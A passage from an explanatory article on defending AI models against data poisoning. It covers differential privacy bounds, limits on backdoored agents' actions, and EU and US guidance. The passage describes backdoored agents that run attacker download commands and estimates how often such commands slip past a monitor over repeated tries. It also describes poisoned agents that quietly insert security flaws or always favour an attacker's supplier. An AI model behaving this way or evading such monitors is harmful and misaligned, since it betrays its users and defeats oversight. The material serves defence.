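Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the probability of each possible outcome of training. It doesn't guarantee a particular answer. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

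For datasets that differ in *k* examples, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose training on clean data would produce a model with a harmful behaviour once in a million runs. With ε = 0.01, adding 250 poisoned documents could raise that to at most about 12 in a million, since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12. With ε = 1, the factor would be $e^{250}$, and the bound would guarantee nothing because it would exceed a probability of 1.

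Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far each example can move the weights in one step and then adding random noise. The limit alone helps in the toy malware filter. If no honest file scores above 10 and the filter counts every higher score as 10, the attacker's twenty files push the threshold to about 5.7 instead of 6.

A smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. An ε small enough to give a useful bound against 250 poisoned documents would probably prevent a language model from learning much of what appears only rarely in its data. NIST includes differential privacy among the defences against poisoning in its taxonomy, but warns that it reduces accuracy.

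### Limiting what a poisoned agent can do

A backdoored agent has to do something harmful for the attacker to benefit, so *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking the agent's actions before they run, though it doesn't test this defence. For example, blocking downloads from unapproved addresses would stop the paper's payload whether the trigger is a rare string, a file path or something nobody has thought of.

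A developer can limit the damage a poisoned agent does by using a list of permitted commands, requiring human approval for risky ones and having a separate model screen each action. The developer can also give the agent access only to what its task requires and run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer.

Screening can fail if the agent encounters the trigger often. In the strongest attack in the paper, the agent produced the malicious command in 50.9% of single tries. If a monitor caught 99% of those commands, about 0.5% of tries would still succeed. Over 32 tries, the chance of at least one success would be about 15%, assuming the monitor's misses are independent. A sandbox limits the damage from commands that get past the monitor.

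Human approval may also fail, because a command that downloads and runs a script can look like a sensible setup step. People who approve dozens of routine commands a day may not check where the script comes from.

All these restrictions make the agent less useful. Software developers often install new packages, for example, and an agent that needs permission to do so saves them less time. But the restrictions also protect against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so they are easier to justify than a defence that only protects against poisoning.

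Restrictions on a model's actions do little against poisoning that teaches it falsehoods, because the answer itself causes the harm. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine performs the same action as one that recommends the right dose. A checker needs the correct answer to tell them apart, and a language model trained on the same web pages may have learned the same falsehood. Checking answers against trusted references would help with well-documented subjects, but there may be no reliable source for an obscure claim.

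A poisoned preference can also cause harm using only permitted actions. An agent allowed to buy office supplies can choose the attacker's company every time. A coding agent can insert subtle security flaws while only writing files, as its user asked. Code review and security tests are more likely to catch those flaws than restrictions on the agent's commands.

### Legal duties and official guidance

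The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses poisoning most directly in two articles on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for managing training data, including its origin and how they collected it, and to make the data as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pretrained components.

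Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most of them, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect shortly before then and delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

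In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary. The 2025 edition describes ways to clean training data and make training more robust. It also recommends that dataset publishers provide hashes and that downloaders check them. It presents these measures as ways to reduce the risk, each with limitations.

In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. The guidance, which is also voluntary, covers split-view poisoning and frontrunning. It advises organisations to record where their data came from, verify it with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. Following this advice would protect an organisation well against images swapped after publication, but hash checks would not detect a false claim that was already on a page when it was crawled.
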